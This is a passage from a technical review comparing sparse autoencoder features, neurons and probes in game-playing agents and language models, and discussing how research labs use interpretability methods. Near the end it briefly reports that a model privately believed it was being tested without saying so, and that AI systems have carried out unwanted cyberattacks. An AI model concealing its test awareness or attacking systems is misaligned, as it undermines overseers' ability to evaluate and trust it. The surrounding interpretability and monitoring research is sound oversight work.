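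The two explanations would not be hard to test separately. To test the first, Zhang could add facts such as "square 17 is a legal move because of this diagonal" and fit new trees to the same features. If the scores in layers 3 to 5 rose sharply, the vocabulary was the problem. Zhang could also let the trees use features from the layer below. Lin and colleagues' remark about chains suggests that a feature with no short description in terms of discs might have a very short one in terms of other features.

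One could test for density by training dictionaries for each layer at several fixed levels of L0, this time with a penalty for reconstruction errors. If the last layer needed many more active features than the others for the same accuracy, its code would really be less sparse. L0 from a single training run can't show this. L0 is also a poor measure of clarity by itself. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the total L0 of several combined SAEs did not reliably indicate how interpretable their features were.

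Lin and colleagues fixed the number of active features in advance, so a denser code would show up as worse reconstruction. Their dictionaries explained more than 60% of the variance in every layer, and the attention dictionaries did worst in the middle layers. These results show no sign that LC0's code simply becomes denser towards the output.

Both tests would also need a network with random weights as a control. With 700 facts to choose from and as few as three examples of a feature being active, a tree with up to ten questions will sometimes succeed by chance.

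### Do language models show the same trend?

There is little sign that features in language models become steadily less clear in deeper layers. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compared SAEs from different layers of Gemma-2-2B using 5,000 pairs of stories, with each pair describing the same subject in contrasting ways. An SAE scores well if at least one feature responds very differently to the two stories, and if at least one responds to the subject much more or less than usual. SAEs from the middle layers scored highest.

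This score depends on the most responsive feature rather than a typical one, and it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features. Across 48 SAEs, it had a rank correlation of about 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. That is a reasonable match, but those scores also have problems.

Some of the game results are consistent with a peak in the middle layers. Zhang's SAE features show this peak at the 0.90 threshold, and Du and colleagues found most of their features for stable discs in layers 2 to 4 of OthelloGPT's eight layers.

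But the results for Zhang's network are different under the stricter threshold, and nobody has run a similar test on a language model. Researchers could run one on the parts of language that a program can check. For example, they could write a few hundred facts about brackets, quotation marks and word order in computer code or simple sentences, then fit trees to the features in every layer. If the share of features with short, accurate rules also fell with depth, the decline would probably come more from how transformers compute than from games.

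## Concepts spread over squares, channels and time

Agents that take a grid or an image as input usually have a separate activation vector for each position, and some also carry these vectors over from one move to the next. A researcher training a sparse dictionary on such an agent has to decide whether each training example covers a single square, a whole layer or several layers together. This choice can affect whether a concept appears as one clean feature or as dozens of fragments.

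### One vector for every square

The most-studied Sokoban agents are convolutional and recurrent. In a convolutional network, each square's new vector depends on the old vectors of that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the map. A recurrent network keeps part of its activity from one step to the next. These agents have three such layers and run all of them three times before each move.

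The version that Taufeeque and colleagues study has a map of 10×10 squares, including a border of wall. Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers per square, or 3,200 in total. One can read these as 100 vectors of 32 entries, or as 32 maps of the whole board, called channels.

Because the weights are the same for every square, a concept probably has the same direction on all of them.

### One feature or a hundred

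A dictionary trained on single squares gets 100 examples from each board. If the concept "a box will be pushed up from here" has the same direction in every square's 32-entry vector, one feature can detect it anywhere on the board. The feature's strengths across the squares then form a map of the planned upward pushes.

Now suppose they join the vectors into one list of 3,200 numbers, so that each board is a single example. A push from one square changes the 32 numbers for that square, and a push from another square changes a different 32. The two directions have no entries in common, so they are perpendicular. An SAE feature has only one direction, so the dictionary needs a separate feature for each square, up to 100 of them. (In a real level it would need at most 48, because the border is wall and an upward push requires free squares above and below the box.)

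Flattening also changes the scores, even when the network is the same. Suppose exactly one square at a time has an upward push, and each of the 48 squares has it equally often. If we test the flattened features against "a box will be pushed up somewhere", each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/48, for an F1 of 0.04. The single-square feature, scored square by square, has an F1 of 1.

A flattened dictionary may also merge squares. If boxes often travel up three squares in a row, using one feature for the whole route incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using one for each square. A dictionary trained on single squares can't merge them because each input covers only one square. For the same reason, it will miss a concept that really involves several squares, unless the network stores the result on one of them.

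The flattened dictionary is better for some concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent copies its next move to every square of the map. A flattened dictionary could represent "the agent will move up next" with one feature that is active once per board, whereas a single-square feature would fire on all 100 squares.

L0 also depends on this choice. Lin and colleagues' LC0 transcoders have 30 active features per square, or 1,920 per chess position. The best Othello dictionaries averaged 219 active features per vector, but each vector represents the whole board.

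Training on single positions also occurs outside games. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on an image-recognition network by sampling activations from ten positions in each image.

### Reading plans square by square

To find out whether a Sokoban agent stores its plans on single squares, Bush and colleagues compared linear probes that read one square's 32 numbers with probes that read the 3×3 patch around it. One set of probes predicted the direction in which the next box to leave the square would go, and another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next arrive. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw puzzle input. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the four directions:

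| Concept | Probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box leaves the square | One square | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Box leaves the square | 3×3 patch | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Agent arrives on the square | One square | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Agent arrives on the square | 3×3 patch | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores these concepts on individual squares, because a larger patch helps much less with the agent's activations than with the raw input. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 led to the same conclusion.

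This seems mostly right, but the gain from the 3×3 patch isn't negligible. For boxes in layers 1 and 3, the patch removes about half of the gap between the single-square probe and a perfect score. Some of the gain could come from the structure of plans, since a box that moves up from one square often moves up from the next. Some could come from misaligned maps. In their own agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that channels can be shifted by up to two squares from the real layout, so the 32 numbers at one position may describe several squares.

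Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses these concepts. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations at chosen squares to make the agent take the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of attempts when they edited the agent's path and in 56–81% when they edited a box's path. Random directions of a similar size worked in 28–34% and 4–32% of attempts, respectively.

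### Many channels for one direction

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and looked at every channel by hand. Their agent has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, which they sorted as follows:

| What the channel tracks | Channels |
|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| A combination of two or more directions | 29 |
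| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern they could identify | 21 |

"A box will be pushed up from here" has three channels, the leftward version has five, and the downward and rightward versions have six each. So the concept is spread over channels even at a single square. This should cause little difficulty for an SAE, because channels in the same layer that rise and fall together form one direction in the 32-entry vector.

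The channels' activations don't all rise and fall together, though. Some channels are best at predicting pushes within the next ten steps, and others at predicting later ones. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Its short-term channels suppress one another, so only the strongest direction stays active on each square. The later push therefore stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

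An SAE might reasonably return separate features for "soon" and "later" here. A researcher who expected one feature might call this feature splitting, but the split would already exist in the network. The long-term feature would also score worse against the usual labels, because Bush and colleagues label each square with the next push only. When the feature correctly marked the push after that, it would count as wrong.

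Labels that depend on the future have another problem, because the agent revises its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a probe first shows the agent planning to push a box down and to the right, but the agent later pushes it another way. A feature could represent the abandoned plan clearly and still fail the test. The study also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for planning. At the start of these circles, the probe's F1 for box directions was only 51%, compared with 68% at matched moments in other episodes. The plan was less finished at those points, so the low score is weak evidence about how clearly the agent represents it.

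### How good are the channel labels?

To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used 17 facts about the current board and future moves to predict each channel's activity. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.66 for the box-direction channels, 0.51 for the agent-direction channels and 0.48 for the combined ones. Even at 0.66, the facts account for less than half of the variance. The average for the unlabeled channels was 0.40, not far below that of the combined ones.

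The researchers call these numbers lower bounds, because yes-or-no facts can't capture gradual changes or plans the agent rejects. They found that facts about the current board alone gave correlations below 0.20, so the channels seem to represent the future. However, the claim that most channels are interpretable rests on visual inspection, and the measured fit is moderate.

The causal evidence is stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box-direction channels to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded 86.3% of the time. Edits based on a linear probe succeeded at most 82.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Editing the agent-direction channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along a probe's direction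 changes things the agent doesn't use.

In another test, erasing what the 59 direction channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, so the plan is mainly, but not only, in the channels labeled as direction channels.

The labels also helped the researchers understand the weights, some of which extend a planned route by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The researchers reasoned that strengthening these weights should stabilise longer routes. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. Few language model features have supported a similar prediction.

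### SAEs compared with raw channels

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a dictionary helps with this kind of agent. They trained SAEs on the 32 hidden-state numbers of single squares, with between 512 and 2,048 features, of which 4 to 16 could be active at once. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable. For the last layer they chose one with eight active features per square, and compared its best features with the best single channels:

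| Concept | Best channel, F1 | Best SAE feature, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Target or box not yet solved | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Target with a box on it | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Agent moves down next | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Agent moves left next | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Agent moves right next | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Every interpretable SAE feature found had a matching channel that was about as good or better. Averaged over the four directions of movement, the SAE features' F1 scores were 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels'. Linear probes that could combine all the channels did about as well as single channels, which left little room for a dictionary to improve on them.

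The network's design may explain this. This type of recurrent layer keeps or erases information by multiplying each channel separately, so it is convenient to store a concept in its own channel. The game also has few concepts compared with the number of channels, so there may be little superposition for an SAE to undo.

The SAE did make one channel easier to interpret. That channel is positive for unsolved targets and boxes and negative for solved targets. SAE feature strengths can't be negative, so the dictionary has separate features for the positive and negative cases, and a reader doesn't need to know what the sign means.

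The target channel also shows how easy it is to underrate a feature. Its map is shifted by one square, as is the map of the matching SAE feature. A researcher who didn't correct for the shift would find that the feature almost never fires on a target and might conclude that it means nothing.

The test used eight active features for 32 numbers, which is not very sparse, and a better dictionary might improve the results. The published scores also cover only the last layer and leave out the directions of box pushes, so they don't show whether an SAE would gather the several channels for one direction into a single feature.

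### An earlier result from a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern in an agent that walks through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16×16 numbers each, and identified by eye 11 channels that track the position of the cheese.

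To test this, they replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese but also something else.

Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers could often redirect the agent. This edit averaged 0.647 on small mazes, on a scale based on how likely the agent was to walk straight to the chosen square. Editing all 11 channels instead of one raised the average only to 0.695.

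Mini and colleagues describe the representation as redundant and distributed. A person can read the cheese's position from any one of these channels, and an SAE trained on single positions could in principle combine them, so redundancy doesn't make the representation hard to interpret. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits did, which is better evidence that the representation is distributed. Some of the information must therefore reach the agent's decisions by routes the researchers hadn't found.

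### Dead features in a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Results are less encouraging when researchers train SAEs deeper in an image-based agent. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 deep Q-networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. A deep Q-network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action, and each of these had fewer than 880,000 learned parameters. After three convolutional layers, the network flattens its maps and passes them through fully connected layers. DuPlessie trained an SAE on the 512-neuron layer just before the output. This layer no longer has separate squares, so a dictionary has to take it as a whole.

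Each SAE had 2,048 features, exactly 50 of which could be active on a frame. Across 2,500 games, 70–85% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 features were live, so the dictionary was smaller in practice than the layer it was trained on.

Dead features can make interpretation harder because they leave fewer live features, which then fire more often. With 50 features active on each frame and 500 live ones, the average live feature fires on 10% of frames. DuPlessie considers features that fire more often than that unlikely to be interpretable. Individual rates vary a lot, and many live features fire at rates where one would hope to find interpretable ones. DuPlessie looked at several of these and judged most interpretable, though "a large minority" were not, but gives no count.

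Feature 748 fires on 8% of frames, most strongly when the player is leaving the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up. It makes moves down or to the right less likely. Feature 63 is harder to explain. It usually fires when the player is heading for the power-up in the top-right corner, but sometimes when there is a ghost to eat nearby.

The dictionary has more than a thousand unused features, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain why the two situations share one. DuPlessie leaves the question open. The network may treat the two situations alike, since the feature encourages a move to the right in both. For a feature this close to the output, "go right" may be a better label than any description of what is on the screen.

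The cause of the dead features is also uncertain. DuPlessie suggests that the game may not need more features, and notes that the best agents had a moderate number of live ones. A curve fitted to the live-feature counts explained 33% of the variation in the agents' scores, but with only 24 agents this is only suggestive. DuPlessie also doesn't describe reviving dead features during training, as researchers often do for language models. Training settings may also explain the many dead features in He and colleagues' Othello dictionaries. The game may contribute too, since it always starts the same way, and the diversity hypothesis would predict less readable features for an agent that sees so little variety.

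### An agent that has to guess the rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses a much simpler task, the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to move nine objects from a board into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket each shape belongs in, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent has to try a move and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it.

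The agent is a six-layer transformer with 256-entry vectors. It receives the board as a list of tokens and chooses an object's column, then its row, then a bucket. The researchers trained the SAE on the vectors at these three choices, so each training example corresponds to a choice rather than a position on the board.

For each concept, such as "the agent chooses a star", they selected all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted the concept as detected if any of them fired. On 10,000 decisions, the results were:

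| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The group of features has perfect recall for buckets, but nearly half of its detections are wrong. Each feature may be right at least 80% of the time, but their correct firings overlap while their mistakes fall on different decisions, so pooling them lowers precision. The researchers acknowledge this known weakness of pooling features.

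Chance could also produce high precision. The researchers discuss a feature numbered 8,720, so the dictionary is very large for a 256-entry vector. If the agent used the four buckets equally often, a feature that fired at random on three decisions would have a 1 in 16 chance of a precision of 1 for some bucket. The researchers don't report a minimum number of firings or a control with a random network.

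Some features are easy to describe. One fires when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which is right about half the time because the agent hasn't yet learned which rule applies. Feature 8,720 fires when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2. Both combine a shape with a bucket, like the chess features that combine several pieces. They clearly correspond to what the agent does, but none of the published examples simply represents "rule 1 is in force", the hidden fact that the agent has to infer. This is unsurprising because the SAE has a built-in bias towards actions.

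### Real spread and apparent spread

The clearest case of a concept that really is spread over squares is the Sokoban agent's forecast of its future reward. In the 2024 study, linear probes on the whole map explained 98–99.7% of the variance in this forecast, whereas probes on single squares explained 41–79%. Probes on the average of all the squares did nearly as well as whole-map probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes indirectly count the squares the agent plans to step on, since each step slightly reduces the reward. Such a count has no single location and varies by degree, so a dictionary of sparse on-or-off concepts would represent it poorly whichever unit one chose.

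Concepts are also spread over layers, at least in some networks. The same researchers trained a Sokoban agent without recurrence and tried to read box directions from it. The best single layer gave an F1 of 63.9%, but all the layers together gave 84.5%, so different layers seem to hold different parts of the plan. An SAE trained on one layer would miss some of it. Similarly, a researcher who examined one layer of LC0 would find only one of the features that represent the bishop's protection.

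By contrast, much of the apparent spread over squares comes from the analyst's methods and assumptions. The hundred features for upward pushes would result from flattening the map, and the shifted channels look meaningless only if one expects them to line up with the board. The chess features that Monroe and colleagues could read only square by square are another example.

People could read many of the Sokoban channels without a dictionary, so the channels support the view that game networks can be interpretable, but they are not evidence for sparse dictionaries. They also come from small networks with an unusual design, which makes them weak evidence about transformers.

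The right unit is less clear for robots, where researchers have recently begun to apply SAEs to networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The SAE in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reads one activation vector at a time, on the reasoning that a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several entries of the vector. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that such networks form cleanly separated concepts, and scores features against events in the robot's recorded behaviour.

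Researchers could use Sokoban to measure how much an SAE's results depend on the unit it is trained on. They could train one SAE on single squares, one on the flattened map and one on all three layers of a square together, then score them against the same list of future pushes. This would take few resources because the agent has only 1.29 million parameters and its code and weights are public.

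## What the comparison implies when no ground truth exists

Researchers study dictionaries in games partly to find out whether they can trust dictionaries for language models, where most features have no ground truth to check against. People could draw at least three conclusions from the game results. A pessimist expects dictionaries to miss even more concepts in language, because they already miss some in simple games. An optimist expects them to do better, because fewer concepts apply at once in a text than on a full board. A sceptic thinks small game networks differ too much from large language models to support either conclusion.

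### Missing concepts in an easy world

Sparse dictionaries miss concepts in games. In chess, linear probes recover piece positions almost perfectly, but the best single features have an average F1 of 0.48. The features do even worse on forks and pins.

Sparse dictionaries won't necessarily miss more concepts in language models than in game-playing networks. Othello is easy for a person to learn and for a program to check, but a board where 64 facts hold at once may be harder for a sparse dictionary to capture than a paragraph of text. The lack of ground truth doesn't make a dictionary miss more concepts, but without it researchers can't easily tell whether a language model's dictionary contains 95% of the model's concepts or 20%.

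Better evidence for pessimism comes from language models themselves. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to train the detector. SAEs did worse than linear probes. The same gap between probes and features appears in chess, but this result concerns a concept that matters for safety and doesn't rely on an analogy with games.

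### Does sparser data solve the problem?

One reason for optimism about language-model dictionaries is that they have far fewer features active at once, relative to the size of the activation vector, than Othello dictionaries do. If density causes the Othello dictionaries' flaws, dictionaries should work better on language models.

We can test this on artificial data, where researchers choose both the true features and how many are active. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features, the rarest were active about three times in a million samples and the most common about six times in a hundred. They also ran a version in which all the features were equally common. This table also includes a smaller test by Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*:

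| Data | SAE design | Active at once, on average | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 equally common features, 100 dimensions | BatchTopK | 20 | 0.1% |
| 3,200 equally common features, 100 dimensions | TopK | 20 | 99.9% |
| 3,200 features, common to rare, 100 dimensions | Three designs | 20 | 7–9% |
| 3,200 features, common to rare, 100 dimensions | TopK | 20 | 43% |
| 256 features, 64 dimensions | Standard | 4–8 | under 5% |

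In Korznikov and colleagues' data, only 0.6% of the features are active at once, compared with a third of the facts about an Othello board. Even so, recovery ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, so sparse data alone don't guarantee a good dictionary. The designs in the first two rows differ only in how they limit active features. TopK fixes the number for each input, while BatchTopK sets a limit for a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

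The dictionaries mostly missed the rare features, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Language is sparse because each of its many concepts is rare. That makes the concepts in any one sentence easier to separate, but it also means that learning each concept reduces a dictionary's training loss less. In Othello, by contrast, each player holds a typical square about 27% of the time. A model's intention to deceive someone may appear in very little of its text, so a dictionary is likely to leave it out.

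Plascencia's test gives a different reason for caution, because its SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly but matched many of the true features poorly. The 256 true features included pairs in which one could be active only if the other was, as with "labrador" and "dog", and the aim was to find out when an SAE would recover such features and when it would merge them. In 200 training runs with ten combinations of settings, and 3,300 more with a faster training procedure, no SAE recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair by the study's definition. Averaged over the runs for each combination, the median true feature's best match in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random directions.

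Training twice as long made almost no difference, and the 20 random starts for each combination ended with nearly the same loss. A researcher who saw only the loss would conclude that training had worked.

However, L0 alone would have been reason to suspect a problem. By the study's figures, these SAEs had 75 to 123 active features for vectors with 64 entries, although 64 directions are always enough to rebuild such a vector. Zhang's SAE for the last layer of an Othello network also had more active features than vector entries. Plascencia tested only the standard SAE with one set of true directions, and notes that later designs might do better. The result is therefore a reason to distrust good reconstruction from very dense dictionaries, but it doesn't show how the best current ones would perform.

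### A change that helps in games and hurts in language models

A sceptic can easily point out that a large language model may have thousands of times as many parameters as OthelloGPT, and that it learned from text about almost everything instead of from one game. It is more useful to ask whether the same experiment ever gives different results on the two kinds of model.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) reports that a network's readout affects which sparse features are recovered. The readout is the final matrix, which turns the network's activations into a score for each possible move or word, and it amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, the same error in the activations produces 10,000 times as much squared error in the scores when it lies along the first direction. A sparse autoencoder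 (SAE) trained on the output scores therefore concentrates on the strongly amplified directions.

Xiao and Wilson compared such SAEs with others trained on a version of the data without the amplification. Either version can be computed exactly from the other, so both contain the same information. In networks that play a bargaining game, the SAE explained 88.0% of the variance in the output scores with the amplification and 91.4% without it. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, removing the amplification raised this share from 76.5% to 86.4%. But in three language models with about 360 to 600 million parameters, removing it lowered the share in 17 of 18 settings.

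The comparison isn't controlled, because the dictionaries also differed in size and training time. Training time alone can matter a lot. In another test, longer training shrank an advantage from 0.0198 to 0.0016. Still, anyone who chose a training method based on the game results would have picked the worse one for reconstructing the language models' outputs.

The sceptic is right that rates and rankings from games may not hold for language. A coverage of 0.48 in chess isn't an estimate of coverage in language, and the best dictionary for Othello may not be the best one for text. Counterexamples from games transfer better. If two dictionaries can score equally well on the usual measures but differ in how well they capture a chess board, those measures alone don't show that a dictionary is good. Anyone who relies on them for language has to explain why text should be different.

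If the sceptic is right that results from games are weak evidence about language models, then neither the successes nor the failures in games should much change our confidence in interpreting language models' features.

### Equal scores for unequal dictionaries

Researchers usually compare language-model dictionaries with measures that need no labels. One is L0. Another is loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

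Loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the network's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. The score is 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the original, and 0 if it is no better than deleting the activations. Deleting a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If the loss is normally 1 and rises to 6 without the activations, a reconstruction with a loss of 1.1 scores 0.98.

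In both chess and Othello, the dictionaries with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096 on the rule-based measures but only matched them on the label-free ones, L0 and loss recovered. Training methods followed a similar pattern. P-annealing performed much like Gated SAEs on the label-free measures, and in chess the Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered, but p-annealing clearly improved the rule-based scores.

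For example, suppose one dictionary has a single feature that fires whenever a knight is on f3, and another has four features with the same direction, each of which fires in a different quarter of those positions. In each position, both dictionaries use one feature and add the same vector, so their L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered are identical. Yet the F1 for the knight is 1 for the first dictionary's feature and only 0.4 for each of the second's. Label-free measures depend on the sum of the active features and how many there are, not on whether the dictionary divides that sum in a way that makes sense to people. Likewise, in the artificial data, TopK recovered about five times as many true features as the other designs but explained no more variance.

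The two kinds of measure agree on how sparse a dictionary should be. As researchers allow more active features, reconstruction improves quickly, then levels off. Karvonen and colleagues found that coverage and board reconstruction were best around this bend in the curve, and that features there made the most sense on manual inspection. This is useful for language models because researchers can find the bend without labels. The evidence comes from two small networks, though, and it doesn't help researchers choose between dictionaries at the same sparsity level.

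Results from labelled tasks on language models support the same conclusion. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer SAE designs had better reconstruction at a given sparsity, but reconstruction may not reliably predict a dictionary's usefulness for practical tasks.

Xiao and Wilson found that which SAEs reconstruct better depends on where the error is measured. In the three language models, SAEs trained without amplification had lower error before the readout in all 18 settings, but SAEs trained on the output scores had lower error after it in 17 of the 18. Neither measure is wrong, but researchers who reported only one would favor different SAEs depending on which they chose.

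They also tested whether SAEs recover known features, using 16 true directions in eight dimensions and an amplification of up to 100. When they created the features before the amplification, removing the amplification raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they created the features after the amplification, removing it lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. By a rough estimate, 16 random directions matched to the true ones would also score about 0.5, so the SAEs did little better than chance under the wrong choice of whether to remove the amplification.

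In this artificial setting, a formula based on the shape of the data, without using labels, correctly predicted which version would work better in all 36 new cases. Xiao and Wilson tried a predictor of this kind on language models, to forecast which SAEs would have features that better identify labels such as a text's topic, but it was less accurate than predicting no difference.

### Choosing a dictionary to catch illegal moves

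A method that needs no labels may still require them for choosing the right dictionary. Cao and colleagues looked in OthelloGPT's activations for a sign that a move had broken the rules. They measured the distance between the activation vectors at consecutive moves and compared each distance with the average at the same point in 2,000 legal games. Their detector gives a move a high score if these distances are shorter from that move on than before it. It uses four distances on each side, so it can score a move only after three more moves.

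The detector's AUROC on the raw activations was about 0.68. It did better on moves to empty squares that trapped no discs (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

Cao and colleagues then ran the same detector on the features of eight types of SAE. Several types improved its performance, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached about 0.75. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped. The study shows only that short steps are correlated with illegal moves, not that the network uses them to represent rule-breaking.

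The detector uses no labels, but Cao and colleagues needed to know which moves were illegal to find that the Gated SAE was the best choice. They had already used board labels in two of the four scores for picking each dictionary type's settings. Without labels, a researcher would have eight dictionaries and no good reason to prefer one, though only some would improve the detector. The best of eight scores also tends to be partly luck, so the researcher would want to confirm it on new games.

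Researchers who have labels could train a probe instead, as Cao and colleagues also did. The SAE-based detector is most attractive when there are no labels, but without labels it is also hardest to know whether the SAE is helping.

### How laboratories use dictionaries now

Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of its results on harmful intent. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods without SAEs could match the apparent benefits of SAEs on several tasks, though it did not rule out that SAEs help with others.

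Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), it now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is the need to find out why AI systems have done things their developers didn't want, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

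These reasons are mostly about urgency. They would favour quicker methods even if dictionaries worked well, so Anthropic's change is weaker evidence against dictionaries than DeepMind's failed test. Anthropic hasn't given up on dictionaries, either. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant.

Anthropic researchers have also developed a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

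Text can express relations that a flat list of features leaves out, such as who is deceiving whom. But the training, like an SAE's, rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A fluent false sentence may be harder to spot than a confusing feature, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Other researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that much of the early evidence for superposition was misread, and that researchers can understand most neurons without a dictionary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also from Goodfire, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour.

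*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. It finds that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron fires on seemingly unrelated text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

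In the Sokoban agent, single channels were at least as good as SAE features, and nearly half of the neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT follow short rules. In LC0, however, chess players found dictionary features much more consistent than neurons. Whether a dictionary is worth training may therefore depend on the network, and comparing its features with the network's own neurons is an easy way to find out.

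### Checks that work without a full answer key

Nobody can list all of a language model's concepts, but researchers can still test particular claims about its features. One basic check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk of false findings to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in emotional scenes. Standard methods found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the scenes, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance.

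The same mistake is easy to make with dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 features. If all of them were useless, but each had a one in a thousand chance of appearing to match a concept, we would expect about 74 to do so. Méloux and colleagues report that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and they want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives.

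A random network is a useful control only if the test requires something the network had to learn. Board reconstruction meets this condition, but automated scoring of language features often doesn't.

Training several dictionaries from different random starts can also reveal features that depend on luck, but agreement among them doesn't show that a dictionary is complete. Huben's ten Othello SAEs kept finding the same few squares and missing the same others.

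Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 clear features and share 800 of them. If each had found a random selection of the network's concepts, we could estimate the total as 1,000 × 1,000 / 800 = 1,250, the way ecologists estimate a fish population from how many fish they catch twice. Each dictionary would then contain 80% of the concepts. But SAEs tend to find the common concepts and miss the rare ones, so two dictionaries will overlap a lot even if both miss thousands. The 80% estimate is therefore probably too high.

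Evidence from both games and language models favours using a linear probe to detect a concept that an overseer must not miss. Probes need labelled examples, but a few hundred prompts about one danger are much easier to collect than a list of everything a model knows. If a probe can read the concept but no feature tracks it, the researchers have also found a concept that their dictionary misses.

Even simpler methods are worth trying. Xiao and Wilson used 600 labelled texts to pick the single SAE feature that best identified, for example, the topic of a news story or the emotion in a message. They also picked the best single coordinate of the raw activations, which requires no SAE. The coordinate had a higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by up to 0.18.

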